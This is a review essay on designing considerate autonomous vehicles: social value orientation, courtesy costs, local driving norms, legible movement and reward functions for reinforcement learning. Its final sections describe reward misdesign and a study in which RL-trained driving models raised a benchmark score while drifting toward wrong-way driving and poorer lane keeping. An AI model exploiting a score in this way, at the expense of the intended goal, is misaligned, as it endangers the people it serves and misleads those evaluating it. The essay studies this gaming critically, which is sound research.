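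These results show that the angle helps to predict movement, but they are weaker evidence that it measures consideration. The estimated angle changed twice in ten seconds, too quickly to reflect a change in the driver's character, and some of the gain may come from fitting an adjustable number to each driver. The same difficulty appears in *SocialTraj* (2025), a later prediction system, which assigned an angle of about 135° to a slow driver who left room in one recorded merge. Under the formula above, that driver would be putting a negative weight on their own reward, as if they wanted to lose time.

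*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which presents a system for generating simulated traffic, criticises the single angle for another reason. The angle sets only the balance between self and other, so it cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone, including themselves, from a selfish driver, who cares a great deal about themselves.

Schwarting and colleagues tested their car's behaviour only in simulation, where they assigned SVO angles to the other vehicles. They did not test whether real drivers would find the car easier to deal with, or whether a prosocial setting would reduce delays or crashes on a real road.

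### Courtesy cost

Sun and colleagues give the car a cost to minimise:

total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, other's cost − best the other could have had)

The last term is the courtesy cost, and λ is its weight. In the ramp example, the human driver's best possible outcome was no delay, so merging ahead costs 3λ and waiting costs 4. The car therefore waits when λ is greater than 4/3, the same threshold as before. Dividing the SVO formula by cos φ gives the car's own reward plus tan φ times the other's, and does not change which option wins. So λ equals tan φ here, and a prosocial angle of 45° corresponds to λ = 1.

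The two approaches separate when the car could do someone a favour. Sun and colleagues consider three versions of "the best the other could have had":

1. The car is not there at all.
2. The car does everything it can to help.
3. The car carries on as it was.

Suppose the autonomous car is now in the main lane and a human driver on the ramp will lose 4 seconds unless the car slows down, which would delay the car by 1 second. Under the first two versions, the car is penalized 4λ for refusing to make room, so it slows down if λ is above 1/4. Under the third, the human driver would have lost those 4 seconds anyway, so the car is not penalized for refusing and gets no credit for helping. It therefore never makes room, however large λ is. Sun and colleagues defend the lack of credit by pointing out that people feel losses more strongly than gains. The third version also respects the car's passengers,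 but it only requires the car not to make things worse for others, which is much less than most people mean by courtesy.

In simulated lane changes, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged ahead of a human driver, who then braked less. When the human driver was going faster, the courteous car merged behind. With a high enough λ, a car facing an obstacle even reversed to block the vehicle behind it, so that an oncoming human driver could pass undisturbed. The researchers concede that this may be impractical. It also shows that a car programmed to be courteous to only one person can get in the way of others.

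Sun and colleagues then tested whether human drivers show courtesy. They used 100 recorded lane changes on a California interstate to infer two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without. On 53 other lane changes from the same interstate, the function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to those the drivers took. People therefore seem to drive as if they cared about the driver behind. They may partly be protecting themselves, since a larger gap also makes a rear-end collision less likely. However, both functions already included a term for the distance to other cars.

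### Courtesy and confidence at roundabouts

Human drivers respond unpredictably, so a car can only estimate how its plan will affect them. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) builds this uncertainty into a reward with three weighted parts. Egoism is the car's own expected safety, comfort and progress. Courtesy is higher when the other driver's behavior stays closer to what it would probably have been without the car. Confidence is the gap in probability between the other driver's two most likely responses, so it rewards the car for making the other driver's response easy to predict.

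Suppose a driver in the main lane has a 90% chance of keeping their speed if no car merges. The chance falls to 20% after an abrupt merge and 80% after a gentle one. The courtesy reward, which runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.32 for the abrupt merge and 0.96 for the gentle one. In both cases, one response has a probability of 80% and the other 20%. The confidence reward is therefore the same for both merges, and a car can increase it by leaving the other driver no choice.

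Simulations of cars entering a roundabout support this. Cars that followed only the courtesy term kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other vehicle and completed the encounter in 4.4 seconds. Egoistic cars kept 8.7 metres and took 4.6 seconds, while cars that followed only the confidence term kept 5.7 metres and took 5.2 seconds. When the courteous car was already ahead, it sped up to get out of the way.

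Wang and colleagues also estimated the three weights for real drivers, using 219 recorded encounters at two American roundabouts and one German one. With these weights, their model predicted the paths of entering drivers one second ahead with 19% less error than a purely egoistic model, and the paths of drivers already in the roundabout with 3% less. The improvement reached 60% in encounters where courtesy dominated, but the researchers selected those encounters using their own estimates, which favours the model.

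At the American roundabout with stop signs, courtesy was the dominant motive of entering drivers 49% of the time. The figure was 31% at the American roundabout with yield signs and 14% at the German one, which also had yield signs. Some of this "courtesy" must be obedience, since a driver who stops at a stop sign avoids disrupting other people's plans whether or not they care about those plans. The comparison between countries uses 25 American encounters and 26 German ones, each set from a single roundabout, so it is weak evidence of a general difference between American and German drivers.

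### Training cars to be altruistic

Other researchers include other people's outcomes in the reward for reinforcement learning, so that the software learns how to help them. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), several autonomous cars in the main lane learn to let a vehicle in from a ramp. In the paper's example, one car slows down and holds back the traffic behind it while two others speed up to open the gap. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) assumes that all human drivers are egoistic, so the autonomous cars must coordinate with each other and, where necessary, influence what the people around them do.

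Slowing down for the benefit of others differs from waiting one's turn because it also delays the drivers behind, who may not be able to see the reason. The group may still gain overall, but those drivers have no say in the delay.

*RACE-SM* (2024) includes social value orientation (SVO) in the reward of a car merging from a ramp. Crosato, Wei and colleagues do the same for encounters with pedestrians in *Human-Centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*. Changing the SVO setting in their system makes the car's driving range from reckless to extremely prudent. This range is useful for designers, but they still have to decide which setting the car should use.

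### Experiments with drivers and simulated risks

In *Safe, efficient and socially-compatible decision of automated vehicles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) had 24 drivers in a truck simulator meet autonomous cars at a junction without signals. One kind of car weighed only its own safety and progress, and another followed RSS. The "socially compatible" car gave some weight to the truck driver's interests and also estimated whether the driver could see it.

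| | Selfish car | RSS car | Socially compatible car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 71 | 68 | 68 |
| Close calls that triggered emergency braking | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| Encounters in which the second vehicle stopped completely | 0 | 16 | 3 |

The considerate car had the fewest close calls without causing many full stops. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of weighing the truck driver's interests from the effect of staying out of the truck's blind spots. The comparison with RSS is also a little unfair. In one close call, the RSS car kept going because it had priority, although under RSS right of way is something that others give. And 22 of the 24 drivers were men, all of them under 29.

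*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared a car that always yielded, one that never did, and one that responded to the other driver. Fifty New York drivers each met the cars 12 times in virtual reality, at junctions with yield signs on both approaches. The responsive car caused less stress and hesitation than the other two. Its decisions came from a neural network trained on human encounters, so the result supports humanlike driving as much as considerate driving. But it is evidence against the idea that people most want a car that always gives way.

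*Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that assesses the risk associated with each road user, weights it by the type of road user, and combines the results to guide the car's decision. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the software reduced overall risk by 26.3% and risk to vulnerable road users by 22.9%. When accidents happened, protection improved by 51.7% for vulnerable road users and by 8.3% for the car.

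HKUST, the Hong Kong university that did the work, described the 51.7% in an announcement as a general cut in potential harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but the figure applies only to accidents. The university also reported that the cars completed their tasks 13.9% faster, so greater care for others did not slow them down. These results come from benchmark simulations, and real pedestrians and drivers might behave differently once they knew how the car treated them.

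### Who sets the angle

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set the car's social value orientation, or that the car could change it to suit the situation. They found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, and they give merging as an example of when a car might become more competitive too. The car would then drive more like a human, but it would give less weight to other people's interests when it needs their cooperation.

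Owners might choose more generous settings than expected. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes five experiments in which people cooperated more when programming a vehicle in advance than when making each decision themselves. Programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent. Verdict, which appears to describe the same research, reports 1,225 volunteers. However, participants also adjusted their programs to how others had treated them, so owners might choose less generous settings after a few months among inconsiderate drivers.

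If companies or governments choose, they have to decide what counts as fair. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) cites a planner that considers total risk, protection for the worst off, equal treatment, responsibility and a limit on personal risk, weighted according to regional guidelines. These principles can conflict. Suppose one path puts only a cyclist at risk, at three in a million, while another gives the cyclist a risk of two in a million and two motorists one in a million each. The first path has the lower total risk, three in a million against four, but the second is better for the person most at risk.

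HKUST presents adjustable weights as an advantage, because some countries put vulnerable road users first and others emphasise traffic flow. Sun and colleagues, however, describe the weight λ as difficult to set and warn that learning it from human drivers may not produce the behaviour people want from a car. This problem affects reward weights in general.

### Comparing seconds and risks

Adding up delays assumes that a second matters equally to everyone. If the vehicle in the main lane is a bus with 40 people on board, a 3-second delay adds up to 120 seconds. The threshold then falls from 53° to about 2° if the autonomous car has a single passenger, who would be delayed by 4 seconds. If the autonomous car is empty and its own time is given no weight, it should wait at any angle above zero. A car might recognise a bus, but it cannot tell that the driver beside it is late for an operation.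 *SocialDriveGen* therefore limits altruism to what a driver can infer about others, such as their safety and comfort, and leaves out their hidden goals.

Risk is also hard to compare between road users. A car endangers a cyclist far more than the cyclist endangers the people in the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that a manoeuvre's risk generally differs from one road user's perspective to another's. It criticises planners that calculate only the autonomous vehicle's risk or assume that everyone's is the same. A planner that minimised only the car's own risk could rate a manoeuvre as safe even if it shifted the danger onto someone else.

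Adding seconds and injuries into one sum could also let enough small delays outweigh a small chance of a serious crash. A fully altruistic car would also give its own passengers' safety no weight, since cos 90° is zero. Schwarting and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems by making safety a separate constraint that every plan must satisfy. SVO then guides only the choice among plans that are safe enough, and RSS also leaves room for courtesy in that choice.

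### What passengers give up

Merging considerately delays passengers only slightly. Someone whose car gives up 4 seconds at two merges a day, 250 days a year, loses about 33 minutes in total. But this total holds only if a second gap arrives. If the next driver in a dense lane would also lose 3 seconds, a car set to 60° waits again, and it could stay on the ramp until the traffic thinned out. Designers would need to count the time its passengers have already waited, which the simple formula leaves out.

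Sun and colleagues suggest making cars more courteous when nobody is on board, but this leaves the conflict unresolved for occupied cars. The programming experiments suggest that people accept some sacrifice in principle, though giving up points in an experiment is easier than letting a line of cars go first when late for work.

### Whether people take advantage

A car that weighs other drivers' interests gives them a reason to drive less considerately. In the ramp example, a prosocial car goes first because this would delay the human driver by only 3 seconds. If the driver speeds up so that the delay would be 5 seconds, the car waits. Estimating other people's SVO can make this worse by shifting delays onto generous drivers. In one of Schwarting and colleagues' simulations, an autonomous car waiting to turn left lets two egoistic drivers pass and then turns in front of an altruistic one,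 who slows down for it.

People also seem less considerate towards autonomous vehicles than towards human drivers. In a driving-simulator experiment, 62 drivers encountered other human drivers and three kinds of autonomous vehicle: conservative, humanlike and aggressive. They were more willing to yield to human drivers than to any of the three. They also braked later when they yielded to an autonomous vehicle, and came closer to it when they did not yield, than they did with human drivers. How often they yielded did not differ significantly among the three kinds, so a car gained no clear advantage from driving conservatively or like a person.

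An online survey by Zhang, Awad and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic*, found a stronger effect of driving style. People cooperated less with conservative vehicles, especially when those vehicles were autonomous. Only respondents with a moderate driving style cooperated less with vehicles simply because they were autonomous. Survey answers are a weaker guide to behaviour than simulator results, but they suggest that people notice when a car gives way easily. Pedestrians may exploit cautious cars in the same way.

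Mind Matters (2021) describes similar results outside driving. In nine experiments with 2,000 participants, people expected AI systems to cooperate as much as humans would, but were less willing to cooperate in return. Yu, Qu and Ge investigate one possible reason in *How Autonomous Vehicles' Mental Capacities Impact Human's Driving Behaviors*, that drivers excuse themselves from their usual moral standards when no person is driving the other car. Automation can also affect how people treat each other. In an experiment by Shirado et al. (2023), *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, people drove small robotic cars over the internet towards each other on a single-lane road, where one had to give way. The study found that automatic safety systems could weaken the drivers' habit of taking turns.

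The evidence is mixed. In *Wait or pass* (2024), participants at intersections waited more often for an autonomous vehicle than for a human-driven one. They may have been wary rather than kind, but the car would have got through either way. Few studies have observed such behaviour on real roads. Hauber, Preis and Engeln, who watched traffic and interviewed 28 people in San Francisco, say there is little real-world evidence on when and towards whom autonomous vehicles should be prosocial.

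Like human drivers, a car can defend itself by yielding less readily to drivers who push in. To do this, it has to distinguish pushing in from the misread intentions that Li and colleagues describe in *Pride and Prejudice*. A driver who closes the gap beside the ramp may be taking advantage of the car, or may have seen it hesitate and concluded it would wait.

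## The view that a car should follow local norms and be easy to read

Sociologists and researchers who study how people deal with machines see misunderstandings between autonomous cars and other road users as the main obstacle to socially compliant driving. For example, when an autonomous car hesitates on a ramp, a human driver in the main lane may think it is waiting and close the gap. These researchers want a car to move in ways that people on that road can interpret, and to interpret other people's movements as a local driver would. Britain's draft safety principles also include understandable behaviour, but only as one of ten requirements.

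### An agreement between two drivers

Markkula and colleagues define an interaction as a situation in which an observer can interpret the behaviour of at least two road users as influenced by a space-sharing conflict. If the car on the ramp brakes for a human driver who never notices it, there is a conflict but no interaction, because only the car adjusts.

Sociologists who study traffic think drivers settle who goes first one movement at a time. Suppose an autonomous car is merging. It speeds up slightly, the human driver eases off, and the car takes the gap. If the human driver had sped up instead, the car would have been pushing in if it had continued on the same path. So nobody can tell from the car's path alone whether the merge was socially compliant.

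*Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who film traffic, lists five elements of movement that road users combine: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine them to make requests, make and accept offers, and show urgency. For example, a driver in the main lane can offer the gap ahead by letting it grow, and another driver can request it by drifting towards the lane marking.

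People also adjust to machines. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) studied robots on city streets and found that people effectively "granted passage" to them by accommodating them. The log of such a trip could show steady progress and no close calls even if the robot had done little to fit in.

### Cars that halt

Drivers often pause to let someone else go, so a stopped car looks like it is giving way. *The halting problem* (Brown, 2021) described how self-driving cars break no traffic rule but stop suddenly when other drivers expect them to keep moving. Brown then studied these stops more closely with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, using 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos.

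The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross just as the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat opens the window and apologises for the car.

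Slowing down near pedestrians and stopping for them are both reasonable, but the car got the order and timing of its movements wrong. It didn't go when the family offered to let it pass. It waited, which signaled that they could cross, and then started moving just as they began to do so.

The same thing happens between vehicles at American four-way stops, where drivers go in order of arrival. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes self-driving cars that stop and take a long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes a car starts moving at the same moment as another driver, then stops again, and the other driver cannot tell whether it is going.

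Human drivers can often tell at a glance what pedestrians are doing. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016) describe two women who walk up to a junction and step into the street. One slows down and looks left, the other looks where the first is pointing, and both stop at the edge of the road. The driver waiting for them sees that they are working out where to go, and drives on. Software that tracked them as two unrelated pedestrians might have kept waiting.

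These videos show in detail how misunderstandings develop, but not how common they are. Enthusiasts filmed and chose the YouTube footage, and the researchers analysed selected sequences rather than counting halts per mile or comparing them with human drivers' mistakes. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) also uses evidence from YouTube to describe similar behaviour at unprotected left turns, where automated vehicles refuse gaps that most drivers would accept, or start to turn and then brake hard.

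Some cars have since become more assertive, though an assertive car can still be bad at reading people's intentions. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco are bending traffic laws and becoming impatient with pedestrians.

### Turning practice into software

Engineers at Nissan asked Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, social scientists at the company, to diagram the states a road user can be in, such as "waiting" or "crossing", and what moves someone from one to another. The two researchers found these diagrams very hard to produce. One man in their recordings was waiting for a light to change, then followed someone else across a few seconds before it did. His posture and gaze might have given some warning, but it also mattered that he was standing in a group, where one person's crossing encourages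 others.

The researchers had their clearest success with a habit they called piggybacking. Suppose a blue car reaches a four-way stop before a yellow one, but a red car crossing the junction blocks it. The yellow car's path is clear, so its driver goes at the same time as the red car. This breaks the order of arrival, but other drivers accept it. The researchers think Nissan's engineers took to the idea readily because the software already tracked the order of arrival and could recognise a clear path.

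The Wall Street Journal describes a Waymo car doing something very similar. At a four-way stop with several lanes, it accelerated along with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, which the newspaper presents as pushy. One way to tell piggybacking from queue-jumping is to ask whether anyone lost a turn they could have used. The blue car could not have gone anyway, so the yellow car caused it little or no delay.

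Negotiation was harder to program. The Nissan team designed a strip of lights meant to replace eye contact and hand waving, and tried it on a remote-controlled toy car in their building. Real negotiation would have required the car to keep observing people and adapting to them in real time, which was far beyond its abilities. The strip became an "Intention Indicator", which shows what the car plans to do but does not let it negotiate.

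Signals like this may still be useful where movement is ambiguous. *Analysis of driver and pedestrian gesture use in the Boston area* (2025) examined recordings of drivers yielding to pedestrians. Gestures were more common where the right of way was unclear than where rules settled it. Drivers used them to sort out who would go, while pedestrians mainly used them to say thank you.

### Movement that shows intent early

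Roboticists call a movement legible if people watching can quickly work out its purpose, and predictable if it matches what they expect. *But where are you going*, a paper on mobile robots in industry, lists both legibility and predictability among the most important issues for people who share space with robots.

The most efficient way for a car to move is often hard for other people to read. *Building pedestrian trust*, the driverless-car company Motional's account of its research, notes that a driverless vehicle may brake over a shorter distance than a human driver would. A pedestrian who sees it still approaching at full speed cannot tell that it is about to stop. Braking earlier and more gently would delay the car slightly but show the pedestrian sooner that it was yielding.

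Suppose the autonomous car on the ramp starts level with a human driver who holds 20 m/s. The car plans to be about 16 metres ahead after eight seconds, and it can get there by accelerating gently the whole way or firmly at the start.

| | Gentle acceleration | Firm early acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| What the car does | 0.5 m/s² for 8 seconds | 1.5 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, then steady speed |
| Lead after 2 seconds | 1 m | 2.8 m |
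| Extra speed after 2 seconds | 1 m/s | 2.25 m/s |
| Lead after 8 seconds | 16 m | about 16 m |
| Speed after 8 seconds | 24 m/s | about 22 m/s |

Speeding up firmly to merge shows the human driver much sooner that the car is going first, and brings the car into the lane closer to the speed of its traffic. But passengers feel a stronger push at the start, and the car has to keep to its plan. If it brakes after speeding up, the human driver is worse off than if the car had sent no signal.

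How much a movement reveals depends on how often drivers with the opposite intention make the same movement. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the car is going ahead:

P(ahead | movement) = P(movement | ahead) × P(ahead) / P(movement)

Suppose half of merging drivers go ahead and half end up behind. If 40% of those who go ahead have gained about 1 m/s after two seconds, but so have 20% of those who end up behind, a driver who sees this gain can be only 67% sure that the car is going ahead. If 30% of those who go ahead gain more than 2 m/s, but only 2% of those who end up behind do, a driver who sees this larger gain can be 94% sure. These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary between roads. Where people often speed up on the ramp and then drop back, a local driver could infer less from the same acceleration. A car's driving therefore has to take account of how people drive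 in a place to be easy to read there.

### Following what everyone else does

One way to pick up local norms is to copy whatever nearby drivers agree on. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, add a penalty to the car's reward function for departing from consistent behaviour around it:

reward = ordinary driving reward − β × Σ (departure from others' average / variance among others)

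The sum covers several features of movement, such as speed and direction, and three groups of cars: those that have passed the same spot, those in the same lane, and those nearby on the road. β sets how much weight the car gives to fitting in. Dividing by the variance makes the car conform most closely where the other cars behave alike. If three cars are travelling at 23, 24 and 25 m/s, their average speed is 24 m/s and the variance is 1. At 18, 24 and 30 m/s, the average is the same but the variance is 36, so the penalty for the same departure from the average is 36 times smaller.

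Landolfi and Dragan compared this "cohesive" car with an ordinary one in four simulated situations.

| Situation | Ordinary car | Cohesive car |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled car that its sensors miss | Crashes into it | Swerves where the others swerved |
| Ambulance approaching from behind | Fails to make way | Moves right with the others |
| Everyone slightly above the speed limit | Keeps to the limit | Speeds up, but not to the others' full speed |
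| All three cars ahead take an exit | Continues on its route | Takes the wrong exit |

The cohesive car could also copy one feature of the surrounding traffic and ignore another. When the surrounding cars drove at the same speed but kept changing lanes, it matched their speed without weaving. When their driving had nothing in common, it drove almost exactly like the ordinary car.

People who watched videos of all four situations rated the cohesive car as safer and less frustrating. Avoiding a crash might explain this, so the researchers ran a second study without the stalled car. The difference in perceived safety shrank, but 83% still preferred to ride in the cohesive car and 91% preferred to share the road with it. One participant wanted to share the road with the cohesive car but ride in the ordinary one. The reported statistics imply that each study had only 12 participants, and none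 of them rode in either car.

The simulator also used very simple physics and gave the car perfect information about the vehicles it could see. A more basic limitation is that many norms require different drivers to do different things. In a zip merge, one driver goes and the next makes room. A car on the ramp could not determine whose turn it was by copying the average movement of nearby cars.

### Learning norms from a crossing game

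Yang and colleagues paired people as a pedestrian and a vehicle in a crossing game where taking complementary roles is central. By comparing successful encounters with failed ones, they found three measurable principles.

The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. A neural network watches one second of movement and estimates the probability of each result: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The uncertainty is then

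h = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each result. Probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% give an uncertainty of 0.54 bits, and 45%, 45% and 10% give 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.58. In the best encounters the uncertainty fell quickly. In collisions it stayed high until late.

The second principle is that the players' aims should fit together. Yang and colleagues calculate each player's social value orientation as an angle at each moment, and the two angles should add up to about 90°. A lower total means both players are racing, and a higher one means both are holding back. The angles are based on how far and how fast each player has moved, so they are weak evidence of consideration, as are the angles inferred from recorded merges.

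The third principle is that players should recognise who has the advantage. The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first, and the other yielded. When the two started equal, the vehicle went first more often. The pedestrian player had more to lose, since they lost 150 points in a collision and the vehicle player lost 100.

Yang and colleagues wrote the principles into instructions for five large language models and tested them on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. Without the instructions, three of the models had a higher estimated collision risk than the human players but went first no more often. With the instructions, the same three had a lower estimated risk than the human players and went first about as often. But each test lasted only two seconds, because the other player was a recording that could not react.

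The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained a small, fast policy to copy the decisions of one of them and let people play against it. This is the AI player whose games outscored those between two people by 43%. Its games also had a total score nearly four times as high as games with a policy trained without the principles. But they scored only 12% higher than games with a policy whose instructions simply put avoiding collisions ahead of going first. Games with that cautious policy must therefore have outscored those between two people by about 28%. A pair lost 250 points for a collision and could earn at most 150 from an encounter, so avoiding collisions probably explains much of the improvement.

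The principles seem to matter more when two copies of the same policy meet. Without the principle about advantage, the copies scored poorly because nothing led either one to yield. The same could happen when two robotaxis meet. Policies that only imitated the human games did not perform as well as the policy with all three principles. The policy trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range of games, apparently because it never learned to recover from a bad start. This suggests that copying good drivers is not enough.

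The game is very different from driving. Players could not steer, each encounter lasted only about six seconds, and players lost only points if they collided. The researchers worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing and did not test the principles elsewhere. In the original games, players did not know whether their partner was a person or a program, whereas drivers can often recognise an autonomous vehicle and may treat it differently.

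Still, the principles make sense on the ramp. The car should settle the order early, do the opposite of what the human driver is doing, and let whoever is clearly ahead go first. The game does not show how to weigh a one-metre lead against a lane of traffic with legal priority.

### Different places, different habits

Local driving depends partly on how the roads are built. Brown points out that American drivers have to work out the order of arrival at four-way stops, while Europeans more often use roundabouts. A car that handles one well might have had little practice at the other.

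Customs also differ between cities in the same country. In Pittsburgh, drivers at a traffic light often let the first oncoming car turn left before they go, a habit known as the Pittsburgh left. A car from elsewhere that set off as soon as the light turned green could hit someone who expected it to wait. In a city without the custom, a car that waited would confuse the drivers behind it.

Landolfi and Dragan's method lets a car adapt to local driving without first collecting local data, since the car follows the drivers around it. They give the example of moving to a country where everyone drives well above or below the speed limit. But the car can only copy behaviour it sees at that moment, so it has no one to copy if it is first at the light in Pittsburgh.

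Companies are already taking their systems to new countries. Zheng (2026) reports in *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* that Tesla's Full Self-Driving is available on public roads in Australia and that Waymo is exploring a robotaxi service there. Zheng's car kept making the same mistakes on Australian roads. Zheng asks whether Australia is ready for such cars, which suggests that the country may have to adapt as well as the software. Better road markings could help a car find its lane, but they would not help it judge when local drivers expect it to give way.

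### Bad norms and copied mistakes

Some local norms are illegal. The cohesive car broke the speed limit because everyone else did, and a driver who makes a Pittsburgh left turns ahead of oncoming traffic that has priority. Supporters can reply that developers could rank norms below the legal and safety rules, as Censi and colleagues do with local rules in their rulebooks. The car would then follow a custom only where the law left it a choice. The reply is sound, but it brings back the problem of the law-abiding car in speeding traffic.

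A norm may also be legal but unfair. Drivers and pedestrians may both expect the pedestrian to wait because the car would do more damage. In the crossing game, the pedestrian player's greater potential loss was one reason to yield, so software that learned this principle could learn to go ahead of people because they are vulnerable. Under Britain's draft principles, cars should instead give extra consideration to those most at risk. Developers could count a legal right of way as an advantage, so that a pedestrian on a crossing would have priority over the car. They would then be correcting the norm to fit their own idea of fairness, as well as learning it from road users.

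Copying other drivers can also go wrong when those drivers have made no mistake. In Landolfi and Dragan's simulation, the drivers who took the exit were going somewhere else. Landolfi and Dragan accept that with enough features to compare, a car will always find something to follow. They suggest choosing β more carefully and see cohesion as a temporary aid for cars that still miss things. Cohesion would also become less useful as autonomous vehicles replaced the human drivers it relies on.

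The Conversation's article argues that unusual situations on the road are probably unlimited, and that people handle them by judgement rather than by finding the most similar case in memory. If so, no list of practices like piggybacking will ever be complete, which is a deeper problem for the researchers' own programme. Yang and colleagues address this by looking for a few general principles behind the practices. Their principles worked in several language models and as rewards in reinforcement learning, though all the tests used the same game.

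Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding on them, suggests a more modest goal in Stockholm University's article. A car should notice when people are making space for it and accelerate promptly to use it. She argues that stopping is not a neutral way to handle uncertainty, because people on the road cannot pause the interaction while the software decides. Engineers still have a reason to prefer stopping. A car that misses an offer delays people, but a car that accelerates into a gap could cause a crash if the human driver beside the ramp has only slowed to look at a sign.

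## Whether these goals can be written as training objectives

When an autonomous car merging from a ramp can't detect whether a human driver has made room for it, waiting will probably cause a delay, while merging carries a small chance of a crash. If the car's software is trained by reinforcement learning, its choice depends on the reward function, so someone has to decide before training how many delays are as bad as one crash.

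Researchers disagree about whether numbers like this can describe good driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) argues that reinforcement learning suits driving, because fleets will produce huge amounts of experience to learn from, but that researchers have designed its rewards badly. Sceptics think any score leaves out something that matters. *Risk-based Socially-Compliant Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2024) gives the example of a car that suddenly merges in front of a heavily loaded lorry. The car may hit nothing and break no rule, but people do not expect a driver to do this. If unusual situations are unlimited, as the sociologists who film traffic suspect, any list of terms would leave out something that matters.

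### What a crash costs

A typical reward function is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × crashes − w₃ × discomfort − w₄ × rule violations

The weights in a reward function set how much of one thing the car should give up for another. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 100 per crash, and the other terms are zero. If it crashes every 10 km, it earns 100 points and loses 100, so it scores the same as a parked car. If it crashes less often, driving scores higher than parking. For parking to score higher whenever the car averages less than 800,000 km between crashes, the penalty has to be 8 million points.

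Even a penalty of 8 million is too low for fatal crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the human rate as one fatal accident per million hours of driving, which is one every 48 million km at 30 miles per hour. A reward function that deducts 8 million for every crash, fatal or not, would allow a fatal crash every 800,000 km, 60 times the human rate. Matching the human rate would require a penalty of 480 million for each fatal crash.

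Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between them. Some official prices already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, but there is none for making another driver brake. At the Department's value, the expected cost of deaths is about 24 cents per kilometre if there is one death per 48 million km. At one death per 800,000 km, it is $14.50 per kilometre, which is more than most trips are worth.

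### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and studied 10 of them closely. They applied eight checks. Four of these identify definite faults:

- The function rewards ways of driving rather than results.
- It disagrees with people about which of two drives is better.
- It tolerates too much risk.
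- It contains a loophole that the software can learn.

The other four are warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description.

To check preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. In the example above, with a 30 km trip, the crashing car earns 150 points and loses 100, so it scores higher than the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the published reward functions, and seven gave the crashing car the higher score.

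Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before each of nine reward functions favoured staying parked. Even the strictest would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they say it should not have to meet real-world standards.

In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function encouraged the car to follow rules of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian, and on a ramp it would penalise merging. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This may explain how such lax functions produced usable driving in simulation. It also means the researchers chose values that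 made the software learn, so the values do not measure how bad they thought a crash was.

### Software that learns the score

Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these papers, perhaps because trial and error had removed them. Later work has found subtler ones. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied driving models that their developers had first trained by imitation and then, in most cases, by reinforcement learning on a benchmark score or something close to it. The score is:

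(no at-fault collision × stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Because the first bracket multiplies the rest, a car that is at fault in a collision with another vehicle scores zero, however much progress it makes. This fixes the flaw that Knox and colleagues found in seven of the nine functions they examined. However, the score gives no weight to driving in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of similar paths, in which one path in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 metres on average. The scores within pairs differed by about 0.00002.

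Some of the trained models had drifted the same way. The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Benchmark score | Driving in the right direction | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 |

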